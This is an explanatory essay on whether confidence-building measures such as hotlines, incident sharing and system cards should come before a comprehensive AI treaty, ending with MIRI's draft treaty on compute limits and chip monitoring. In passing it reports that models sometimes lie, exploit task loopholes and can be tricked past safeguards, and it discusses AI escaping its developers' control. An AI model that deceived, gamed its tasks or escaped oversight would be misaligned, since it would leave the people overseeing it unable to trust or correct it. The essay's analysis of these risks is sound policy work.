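# Should confidence-building measures come before a comprehensive AI treaty?

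## What confidence-building measures are and how they differ from treaties

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps, usually voluntary, that make the actions of rival states more transparent or predictable without limiting what they may build. A familiar example is a hotline between two capitals. A comprehensive AI treaty would be a binding agreement among the leading AI states, open to all others, that limits or halts development of the most capable AI and checks compliance. No such treaty exists, and people who want governments to reduce the dangers of AI disagree about whether CBMs should come first.

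Many arms-control practitioners would begin with hotlines, notifications, data exchanges and narrow agreements, because such steps came before the large nuclear treaties. Many people in AI safety answer that the nuclear sequence took decades, while AI that can do the full range of human mental work may arrive within a few years. In that case, a treaty that takes decades to reach may come too late to matter. But if such AI takes longer to arrive, an early push for a comprehensive treaty could fail and use up goodwill that smaller agreements needed. The United States and China have started with small steps. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, reports that they agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

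### Limits on one side, information on the other

Arms control means agreed limits between states on developing, making, holding or using a weapon or technology. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that these limits can apply at any point in a weapon's life. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty aims to keep the underlying technology from spreading. The ban on anti-personnel mines forbids the weapon but not the technology behind it. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed both sides to have strategic nuclear arms but capped the number. Other rules govern only how an army may use a weapon in war.

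The United Nations disarmament office describes confidence-building measures (CBMs) as "planned procedures" to prevent hostilities, avert escalation, reduce military tensions and build trust. Puscas (2022) adopts this definition for military AI in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, adding that CBMs need not limit a country's own development of AI, do not address the root causes of a conflict, and cannot replace treaties.

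An arms-control treaty limits capability, while a confidence-building measure (CBM) changes what rivals know about each other and how they communicate. One way to classify a proposal is to ask what each side would have to give up if both complied perfectly. Under an arms-control treaty, at least one side must forgo a weapon, hold fewer of them, or refrain from using one. Under a hotline agreement, both sides keep everything they had and can go on building. Lonergan uses similar reasoning to class the September 2026 arrangements as CBMs rather than arms control, because they restrain neither country's AI work, leave the balance of AI power unchanged, and include no enforcement or verification.

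Information can prevent a war that would otherwise begin by mistake. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, traces this idea to the aftermath of the Cuban Missile Crisis. American and Soviet leaders accepted that war might come, but both wanted to make sure it would not start by accident. The study also describes a modern case in which an autonomous weapon fires on another country's troops, and that country's government cannot tell whether the attack was a deliberate signal or a malfunction. If the two militaries have a working communication channel, the government can use it to ask which it was.

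The line between CBMs and treaties is blurred in places. One of the four categories of CBMs that CNAS takes from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins is "limits on military readiness and operations". For instance, a promise to keep autonomous vehicles out of a disputed strait restricts where a state sends its vehicles but not how many it builds. Since arms control can also cover the use of a weapon, some agreements of this kind could be called either CBMs or arms control.

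Confidence-building measures and treaties are also easy to confuse because both depend on transparency. Verification is how each party checks that the others are keeping an agreement, so it requires an existing commitment. Foreign officers can build confidence by visiting a military exercise even where no limits exist, but if they visit to count missiles against an agreed ceiling, they are verifying compliance.

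### The main types

Five tools recur in the Cold War record:

- A communication line lets leaders reach one another in a crisis. Washington and Moscow signed a memorandum creating their hotline in June 1963.
- In a data exchange, states send each other facts about their forces or facilities on a regular schedule. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention began one in 1987, according to UNODA's *Confidence Building Measures*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.
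- A notification tells another state in advance of a planned activity, or promptly of an accident. The 35 states at the 1975 Helsinki conference on European security adopted notification of military activities.
- Observation lets one state's representatives watch another's forces at work, and the Helsinki measures provided for this as well.
- Rules of conduct tell forces how to behave when they meet. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between American and Soviet ships.

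The American and Chinese plans for AI use the same kinds of confidence-building measures. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a dialogue due in Shenzhen in November 2026 was meant to produce a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents and the sharing of testing methods.

How much CBMs achieve depends on the interests of the states involved. Puscas lists the usual failures: states carry out only the parts that suit them, deceive, or change course when domestic politics changes. CBMs had mixed results on the border between India and China. CNAS notes that the several CBMs in place there did not prevent the clashes of 2020. But both sides generally refrained from using firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005, and CNAS thinks this probably kept the death toll down.

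### Scope, legal force and verification

How much an agreement covers, whether it binds the parties, and whether anyone can check compliance are three separate questions. People often combine them by describing the choice as one between small voluntary gestures and large, binding, verified treaties.

International commitments vary in how binding they are. A treaty is legally binding. A politically binding commitment is a public promise that a government can break legally, though doing so damages its reputation. Voluntary practices are weaker still, and unwritten restraint is the weakest. The Missile Technology Control Regime, for example, limits exports of certain missiles through an informal arrangement rather than a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs on a tacit understanding, which Lamberth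 and Scharre count as a success for arms control.

Verification varies just as much. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspections. Under SALT I, the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the superpowers, each side relied on its own intelligence services to check the other's compliance. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions require states to be open about destroying their stocks but do not require formal inspections.

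Lamberth and Scharre go further and conclude that legal status has had little effect on whether arms control succeeds. They argue that states comply because they fear a rival will answer a violation in kind. They rely on a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that reciprocity was the key to compliance with the laws of war. The finding deserves weight, but it concerns conduct in wartime, when each side can usually see what the other has done. An AI treaty would have to restrain peacetime development inside data centres, where a violation might stay hidden for a long time, and states cannot respond to a violation they haven't noticed.

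Two agreements show why the three questions need separate answers. One is the ban on blinding lasers, a protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It is legally binding but narrow: it forbids the use of laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, and it doesn't limit a laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre judge that it has worked so far. The ban is arms control by the definitions above, but someone who favours small steps could also call it a small step, so a small step is not always a CBM.

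The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is the opposite case. It is a binding ban on the development, production, acquisition, transfer and stockpiling of a whole class of weapons, but the word "verification" does not appear in it. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a paper by Filippa Lentzos for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, explains the omission. The materials, equipment and know-how for a weapons programme are also used in ordinary medicine and research, and germs reproduce, so inspectors cannot keep accounts of them as they would of uranium. A British minister told negotiators in 1968 that "no verification is possible" in the usual sense of the term. Instead, the treaty requires parties to consult one another and allows them to complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.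 The Soviet Union and Iraq both ran offensive programmes in violation of the treaty, according to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*.

In 1986 the members tried to repair some of the damage with CBMs, eleven years after the treaty itself took effect. Each state was to report every year on its laboratories, its defensive research, unusual outbreaks of disease and similar matters. The parties "became obligated" to report, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)*, and Lentzos classes the reports as politically binding, so they were not voluntary in the ordinary sense. Even so, they have been a weak substitute for inspection. *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* (2024) lists low participation, doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate, and too few people analysing them.

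A comprehensive AI treaty would have to be broad, binding and verified all at once. A binding AI treaty already exists. The Council of Europe opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in 2024. Its *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) counts 21 signatures, including that of the United States. In May 2026, the European Union became the first party to ratify the convention, which covers the protection of rights, not arms control.

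### The AI terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. In this debate, a timeline is a forecast of when somebody will build either.

The second term has recently acquired another meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the White House announced the change the same day in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new name covers whatever US law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*), so it would include software such as a spam filter. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, notes that the phrase was already a term of art. When the US and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026,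 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), they were agreeing to talk about AI in general. The name is not evidence that either government had taken up the question of machines that surpass people at everything.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. CNAS discusses a limited military case, in which commanders cannot recall a drone because it is out of radio contact when a ceasefire begins. But people in AI safety usually mean a highly capable system that nobody, including its makers, can shut down. Chinese and American experts have discussed loss of control, along with CBMs and shared terminology, in unofficial meetings, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in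 Beijing.

A confidence-building measure such as a hotline helps when one government might misread another. A hotline could also carry a warning that an AI system had escaped its operators, which might save valuable hours, but it places no limit on building such a system.

A treaty that limited AI would need something to measure. One candidate is a compute threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Whether any such unit would work is disputed. Naval treaties once counted tonnage, but R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from an American free-market think tank, argues that "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain".

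### Incrementalists and treaty advocates

Incrementalists want small, achievable steps first and ambitious treaties later. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), for example, says that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking".

Someone can support small steps without being an incrementalist. R Street advises the US government to talk but sign nothing, because it fears officials will slide into binding commitments. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the present dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical best practices rather than become an arms-control-style deal. An incrementalist could support the same exchange in the hope that it would lead to such a deal.

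Treaty advocates want the leading AI states to negotiate binding limits on advanced AI as soon as possible. They need not object to a hotline. They disagree with incrementalists about what governments should spend the next few years negotiating, and much of that disagreement depends on how soon each side expects AGI. Someone who comes to expect it in three years instead of thirty may change sides without changing their views on diplomacy.

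## The practitioners' case for starting with small steps

Incrementalists usually start with two armed governments that distrust each other, rather than with a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and ask what those governments could agree on this year. They argue that rivals who agree on little else still want to avoid a war that neither of them chose, but that nobody can yet write a limit on AI that both sides would read the same way, or check that each side is keeping to it. Smaller measures, in their view, require little of governments and can be adopted now, and officials who work on them learn the vocabulary and habits that negotiators of a later treaty would need.

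Most of the people who make this argument study weapons and war, and they form a fairly small circle. Paul Scharre wrote the 2021 CNAS study with Michael Horowitz and the later article on arms control with Megan Lamberth. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) sets out what a wider group from AI companies, government, universities and civil society proposed at a workshop run by OpenAI and a security research lab at the University of California, Berkeley. Two of its named authors came from CNAS, so the agreement among these papers is less independent than it looks.

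### Shared danger without trust

Horowitz and Scharre base their proposals on an interest they think every country shares in avoiding accidental war. AI creates new ways for accidents to happen. A naval officer ordered to defend a territorial claim without starting a war can judge what those orders require as a confrontation develops, whereas an autonomous boat acts on its programming, and its commanders can't foresee every encounter. This difference has narrowed since 2021 because current AI systems can interpret broad instructions. But the other navy still can't tell what instructions the boat received or whether it is following them.

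Speed adds to the danger. Some Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans of "hyperwar", both meaning fighting too fast for people to direct. Each side might hand decisions to machines only because it expects the other to do the same. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University describes how such a conflict could start in peacetime. One country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious network activity. The other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened.

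Confusion over whether a person or a machine made a decision is older than modern AI. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 civilians, after its Aegis weapon system misidentified the airliner as a military aircraft. Shoker and colleagues recount that the commander of another American ship nearby correctly judged the plane to be civilian, but thought the Aegis system more reliable than his own judgement and did not pass his assessment on.

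Some evidence suggests that people in Beijing share these worries. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, argued for confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI, citing the 1972 US-Soviet naval agreement as his example. In a 2021 position paper quoted by Lonergan, the Chinese government warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation. Statements like these commit a government to very little. CNAS (May 2026) argues from shared interests instead, calling military AI the most tractable issue between Washington and Beijing because both want strategic stability and to avoid unintended escalation.

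The argument works only where countries share an interest, and Horowitz and Scharre give cyberspace as an example where they do not. Diplomats have tried for years to agree on CBMs for cyberspace, but they got stuck on basic definitions, and some countries wanted to avoid any limit on what they do there. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that the United States, China and Russia have no clearly shared interest in how states behave online. This is a problem for the incrementalists, because several of the AI accidents they fear most, including Jiang's, begin with a cyber operation.

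Tsinghua CISS recommends starting with misuse of AI by non-state actors, such as criminals or terrorists who use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Neither government gains from such misuse, and they can talk about it without discussing their own arsenals.

### Why limits are hard to write and harder to check

Two governments that wanted to limit military AI would first have to define what they were limiting. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century states agreeing on "No industrialization". Those states did regulate particular industrial products, such as submarines and exploding bullets, but often guessed wrong about how the technology would develop. For example, before the First World War they outlawed poison gas delivered by projectile. Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, was technically legal because Germany released the gas from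 canisters.

AI is at least as hard to define. Many militaries already say they will keep weapons under human control, and Jiang wants China and the United States to agree on one definition of "meaningful human control". Otherwise both could use the phrase while giving their weapons very different degrees of autonomy.

Compliance is also hard to check, because a drone with advanced targeting software can look just like one without it. An inspector could examine the code, but the owner could change it as soon as the inspector left, and changing software is much easier than building another missile. Lamberth and Scharre consider devices that would monitor a weapon's software continuously and report any change, but these need further technical work. If an army updated its software for ordinary reasons just before a conflict, its rival might see the alert and conclude that it was cheating.

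Even perfect inspection might not help. Lamberth and Scharre take this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who asked in 2020 why arms control is so rare. A state will not accept a limit unless it can see that its rival is complying. But the evidence that proves compliance may also reveal the rival's weak points, which the state could exploit in an arms race or a war.

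An agreement is possible only if inspectors can see enough to satisfy the other side without seeing enough to endanger the state they are inspecting. This is possible with missile silos, because a satellite photograph may show how many there are and reveal little about how to defeat the missiles inside. It is harder with software. To confirm that a drone obeys a rule about targets, inspectors may need to study how it recognises them, and anyone who knows that may also know how to fool it. The owner can also rewrite the code afterwards, so one inspection isn't enough. Both problems increase the amount of inspection a treaty would need, perhaps past what any government would allow.

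Lamberth and Scharre mention, as a future possibility, software that could check another program's behaviour without exposing its private details. If it worked well, it would ease the trade-off.

Coe and Vaynman's reasoning supports measures that need little inspection. A hotline places no limits on either side, so neither has to inspect the other's laboratories to be sure it isn't falling behind. A side that doubts a report it receives can ignore it, but the hotline gives it no way to check whether the report is true.

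Some limits also need little inspection because they cover things that outsiders can see. Ulrich Kühn and Heather Williams, who study nuclear arms control, argue for limiting behaviour instead of arsenals, an approach called behavioural arms control. Applied to AI, it would regulate only what a machine does and leave states free to write any code they like. Other navies could watch whether a crewless ship kept its distance, for example. Lamberth and Scharre suggest a related method for physical features. States worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, autonomous or not, because outsiders can see a drone's size and weapons but not whether it is autonomous.

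Lamberth and Scharre acknowledge two weaknesses in the method. A state can change a machine's behaviour overnight with a software update, and many of the most worrying uses, such as AI inside a nuclear command system, produce no behaviour that a rival could observe.

Most of this reasoning concerns AI in weapons. It is much less decisive against limits on training very capable models, because that training takes large numbers of specialised chips. Lamberth and Scharre acknowledge this. They call shaping the technology the most important step that American and allied policymakers can take, and they consider computing hardware an especially useful point of control. But the policies they recommend include restricting China's production of advanced chips and keeping Chinese firms dependent on American technology, which few Chinese officials would regard as confidence-building.

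### What small steps cost

Small measures are also quicker to agree on because they can involve fewer parties than a treaty, and so less bargaining. Because many are voluntary, a government does not stake its full credibility on them and can amend or drop them if the technology changes. Shoker and colleagues value this flexibility because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Negotiators could begin with a loose arrangement and make it more specific as they learn more.

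The state of nuclear diplomacy strengthens the case. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. In May, the five-yearly review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, casts doubt on whether the Cold War model of arms control can work among three nuclear peers with unresolved disputes. If that is right, governments that turn down small steps are unlikely to get a large treaty instead and may get nothing.

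Perry World House also answers the worry that AI develops too fast for any agreement. It argues that the pace that matters for reducing nuclear risk is how quickly armed forces can absorb AI into their training, doctrine and routines. They do this slowly, so an agreement reached today would deal with capabilities that will keep changing for years.

That is a reasonable point about armies, though they may now be adopting AI faster. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre expected military use to be limited and incremental in the near term. By September 2026 China's state security minister was writing that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran. The point also doesn't apply to AI companies. A model could escape its developers' control or help someone attack a power grid even if no army had adopted it.

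Even small measures carry risks. Horowitz and Scharre note that helping a rival test its military AI might give it better weapons as well as fewer accidents, so a government would have to decide whether it feared the accidents or the better weapons more. A formal code of conduct carries a different risk. A country that cut back its own military AI because it believed others were following the code would be exposed if they cheated, and Horowitz and Scharre think democracies are more likely to keep their word.

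Another risk is agreeing too early on too little. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, accepts that a grand bargain may be too ambitious. But he warns that if the two countries settle only what they can agree on today, they could lock themselves into rules that become obsolete as AI develops. Shoker and colleagues would reply that a voluntary measure is easy to discard. Formally it is, but officials may be slow to reopen something that took them years to arrange.

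### Habits, vocabulary and later treaties

Incrementalists also expect working on small steps to be useful in itself. Kelly and colleagues' case centres on the habit of talking. Lamberth and Scharre want states to build a pattern of cooperation by pursuing "low-hanging fruit", measures that hardly anyone would object to.

Some of this learning can happen in unofficial talks, often called Track II, where academics from rival countries meet and nobody can commit a government to anything. Horowitz and Scharre see this as both the attraction and the limit of such talks. Some of the academics may later join their governments and take what they learned with them. Jiang and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, whose proposals are discussed here, are both participants in a Track II dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Neither government has publicly endorsed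 their proposals.

Public principles can help officials inside their own ministries. Someone who wants more testing before the army fields a new system can point to a document the minister has signed. Officials also need to learn more about AI. Participants at the OpenAI-Berkeley workshop worried that policymakers might not know what AI companies in their own countries could already do, which would make it difficult to give assurances to anyone else.

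The arms-control department of China's foreign ministry is formally responsible for AI and also handles nuclear weapons and missiles. AsiaOne reports that in Washington several agencies share responsibility for AI, and none is equivalent to the Chinese department. American officials may therefore have more to gain from practice, if only because they have to work out who should attend talks.

Whether habits like these lead to treaties is a separate question. Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control builds on earlier success. Ancient prohibitions on poison helped bring about the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons, and the campaign against landmines probably made the ban on cluster munitions possible. But in each of these examples one limit led to another, so they are weak evidence for the incrementalist claim that a hotline or an exchange of information leads to a limit. Incrementalists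 rely mainly on the Cold War to support that claim.

Lamberth and Scharre also count more than 15 arms control meetings among the leading military powers between 1868 and 1938, and conclude that even modest results require great patience. A treaty advocate could use the same figure to argue that the method is too slow.

These writers make modest claims for small steps. Lamberth and Scharre say their steps may improve the odds of later success but don't guarantee it. Horowitz and Scharre say CBMs are no panacea and present their list as ideas for study, without advocating any of them. They think a dialogue that builds trust can be worthwhile even if nothing follows from it, but they warn that a vague code of conduct might take momentum away from broader cooperation. Puscas, in the UNIDIR paper, says CBMs cannot replace treaties. Lonergan says only that they could potentially reduce tensions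 and the risk of accidental escalation. CNAS wrote in 2026 that talks could "at best" stop AI from setting off crises and help leaders halt a slide into conflict. Shoker and colleagues come closest to the full incrementalist claim when they write that CBMs can start small and build into formal rules, but they offer this as a possibility.

The practitioners mostly argue that small steps are worth taking. Someone could accept nearly everything they say and still believe that a treaty should come first. The stronger claim, that governments should take small steps before attempting anything larger, also depends on the premise that a treaty is out of reach for now.

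### The measures proposed

Specialists in war and weapons mostly propose measures for military AI. The OpenAI-Berkeley workshop dealt with foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and proposed measures that companies or governments could carry out.

| Measure | Who proposes it | Military AI only? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident line | Jiang, in AsiaOne; Shoker and colleagues | Jiang's version only |
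| Incident sharing | Shoker and colleagues | No |
| Notice of deployments | CNAS | Yes |
| Openness about testing | CNAS; Shoker and colleagues | CNAS's version only |
| System cards | Shoker and colleagues | No |
| Marking of AI-made content | Shoker and colleagues | No |
| Joint exercises and shared safety data | Shoker and colleagues | No |
| Rules for autonomous vehicles | CNAS; Lamberth and Scharre | Yes |
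| Human control of nuclear use | CNAS; Jiang, in AsiaOne | Yes |

An incident line is a hotline for AI accidents. A government whose AI system had done something alarming would use it to tell the other side that the action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, before the other side treated it as deliberate. Admitting that something went wrong, and perhaps that the government lost control of the system, is embarrassing but reveals little about how the system works.

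The main doubt about a hotline is whether anyone would answer. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the US defence secretary. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Jiang and Sisson worry about crises that leave only minutes to respond. If automated systems attack each other faster than people can follow, a phone call can't stop the exchange, though it might keep the two governments from escalating afterwards. Shoker and colleagues suggest that a hotline may work only between parties who already agree on the dangers.

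Under incident sharing, companies or states would report failures and near misses to a common database, as airlines do, so that others could avoid repeating them. Workshop participants suggested concentrating on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected model behaviour, but they could not agree on what should count as an incident. A model found to be capable of designing a dangerous chemical is a different kind of problem from a thousand people using an ordinary model to write spam. Reports might also expose trade secrets or users' private information, so the participants considered anonymous reporting and trusted third parties. Incident sharing would also require funding for staff.

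Under a system of deployment notices, a military would tell its rival where it was about to operate autonomous systems, at least in disputed areas. Horowitz and Scharre would pair the notices with a direct channel between militaries, so the rival could ask how a vehicle was likely to behave. But a notice reveals the location and time of a deployment, which a navy on a sensitive mission would prefer to keep secret.

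States could also be more open about how they test military AI. They may be tempted to field systems they haven't tested properly because they fear falling behind and suspect other states of doing the same. Horowitz and Scharre propose that governments publish their testing procedures without revealing what any particular weapon can do. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of weapons, promoting the practice without releasing the reviews. Shoker and colleagues suggest a more cautious version, in which a government would disclose only which uses of AI need special approval and who must give it.

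A system card is a document that describes what an AI model is for, where it fails, and what happened when testers tried to make it misbehave. It tells outsiders about a model's abilities without giving them the model or the means to copy it. For defence systems, Shoker and colleagues would also include the risk that operators rely on the machine too much. Their main reservation is that outsiders can't easily confirm what a card says. A company often describes the model before its final safety training, while the public can use only the finished version. Confirmation is even harder between rival states, since each may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its AI can do.

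Marking AI-made content would help governments tell real messages from forgeries during a crisis. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. Developers can embed a hidden signal, or watermark, in what a model produces, or attach a cryptographic record of a file's origin. Either could reveal which model made an image and sometimes who used it. But watermarks are easy to defeat, and just compressing an image can remove some of them. A state can still promise to mark its own diplomatic material without anyone else's agreement.

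In joint exercises, officials and engineers from several countries would practise together. They might attack a model to find out what harm it can do, which engineers call red teaming, or talk through an imaginary emergency. People who take part learn one another's emergency procedures and sometimes discover that their own do not work. NATO's cyber defence centre already runs an exercise called Locked Shields, which drew more than 2,000 people from 32 countries in 2022. But an exercise run by an alliance shows little about what rivals would do, and the workshop's participants noted that even simulations are hard to arrange where trust is low.

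AI companies could also share the questions they use to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, for example about chemical weapons. This would help small companies that cannot afford their own experts, but it would also circulate a list of dangerous questions, some of which fall under export-control law. Shoker and colleagues recommend starting with material that is already public. They point out that companies can share safety research and hold back research on making models more capable, because the two are largely separate.

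Horowitz and Scharre's most developed proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for autonomous aircraft and ships. They model it partly on the 1972 naval agreement and partly on prize law, the old European rules on which ships a captain far from home could attack or seize. Captains then, like autonomous systems now, had to act for long periods without instructions. The agreement might forbid autonomous ships to fire first, require states to mark them with lights or radio signals, and keep them out of certain areas.

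These rules demand little disclosure because other navies can watch the ships, but states can be tempted to break them. Before the First World War, the law required submarines to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship. Surfacing left them open to attack, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. In 1998 and 2014, the United States and China made agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, but the incidents continued.

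In their last proposal, Horowitz and Scharre would have nuclear states promise that a human will make every decision to launch. President Biden and President Xi endorsed the principle of human control over nuclear weapons in November 2024. The promise would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills a country's leaders. The Soviet Union reportedly built one that was partly automatic. Banning such systems could make a false alarm more dangerous, because leaders who are sure of retaliation feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. A companion measure would forbid nuclear weapons on crewless bombers and submarines.

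Sisson and Jiang extend the idea to cyber operations. Sisson would allow only humans to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or other strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own.

Rivals cannot verify this kind of promise because they cannot see inside each other's nuclear command systems. That does not worry Horowitz and Scharre much. They expect most states to sign only if they already run their nuclear forces this way, so cheating would do the other states little harm. By the same reasoning, the promise would change little about what those states do.

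## The case for a comprehensive AI treaty now

Treaty advocates argue from five premises: superintelligence may arrive within years, nobody knows how to make it safe, one developer's failure would harm everyone, only binding limits can stop a race, and delay makes those limits harder to verify. Someone who accepts all five can still want a hotline, but will not think it deals with the main danger.

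The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full draft treaty with commentary on each article. Two months earlier Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, had argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough for the treaty, so the case for it does not depend on Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger claim.

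### The five premises

Superintelligence may come soon because AI could take over the work of improving AI. Scher and colleagues cite experts whose median dates for this handover range from 2028 to 2033, and they think AI systems might then produce substantially superhuman successors within months or a few years. The premise requires only a fair chance that the time left is short compared with the time a treaty takes, not confidence in any particular forecast.

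The claim that nobody can make superintelligence safe rests on how developers build AI. They use an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read those numbers and say with certainty how the model will act in a new situation. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have yet to solve far easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks.

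Some AI companies hope that AI itself will solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be capable enough to do this quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on. They acknowledge they do not fully defend the claim that alignment is this hard. Instead, they compare the risk with others that society already controls strictly, such as nuclear accidents, which are hundreds of times less likely. This comparison is only partly helpful, because reactor safety rules do not require the world to give up decades of progress in a whole technology.

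Superintelligence that escaped its developer's control would threaten people everywhere, so it would not matter much who had built it. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk on an earlier draft, contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage over rivals, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too. A limit would therefore have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer might need a couple of years.

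Binding limits matter because each developer expects the others to continue. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. Every company might prefer that all of them stopped, yet none gains much by stopping alone. Better information does not solve this problem. It could make it worse, because a government that learns its rival is training a larger model has a new reason to hurry. Voluntary promises would also leave each side suspecting that the other was hiding something.

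The premise about delay depends partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years and about 15 in eight. Intelligence agencies can find a data centre with 100,000 chips from its size and power supply, but they would struggle to find 15 chips in an office. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations required about sevenfold by itself.

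Waiting also gives chips time to spread and governments time to build secret facilities. Once someone trains a dangerous model, inspectors would have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones. Scher compares continuing AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, knowing the edge is getting closer but not where it is.

One benefit of delay is that it would give engineers time to develop chips that could report securely on their own use, so inspectors would not have to be in the building. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this would take two to five years. But cheaper training might make the chips inadequate before they are ready.

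### What the MIRI draft would require

The United States and China would govern the agreement through an executive council, which could later admit other members. The council would act only by consensus. A technical body would handle daily work, such as tracking chips, and either country could veto its decisions. If a limit suddenly looked unsafe, the body's director could change it immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

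The central rule is a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ceiling is low even by 2025 standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much compute to train its V3 model, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

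To enforce a limit on operations, inspectors need to know where the chips are. The draft would require every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip used for AI, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed this threshold by accident. They would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with an undeclared cluster just below the threshold could train a small model but would need years to train a forbidden one.

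Governments would have 120 days to register their clusters. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips or more would be fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be hard to find. New chips should be easier to track because few factories make them. Scher roughly estimates that three plants produce all the main processors for AI chips. Companies could keep their chips and sell access to existing models while inspectors, cameras and power measurements checked that nobody was using the chips for banned training.

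The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Inspectors would interview scientists, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, though Scher called it one of the plan's weak points.

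Under the MIRI draft, a country that suspected a hidden data centre could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, up to 20 times a year. But the council decides by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, much as permanent members of the Security Council can under the Biological Weapons Convention. Both countries would still have inspectors at declared sites and could use their own intelligence services. The veto would matter most at undeclared sites, where a country would go to cheat.

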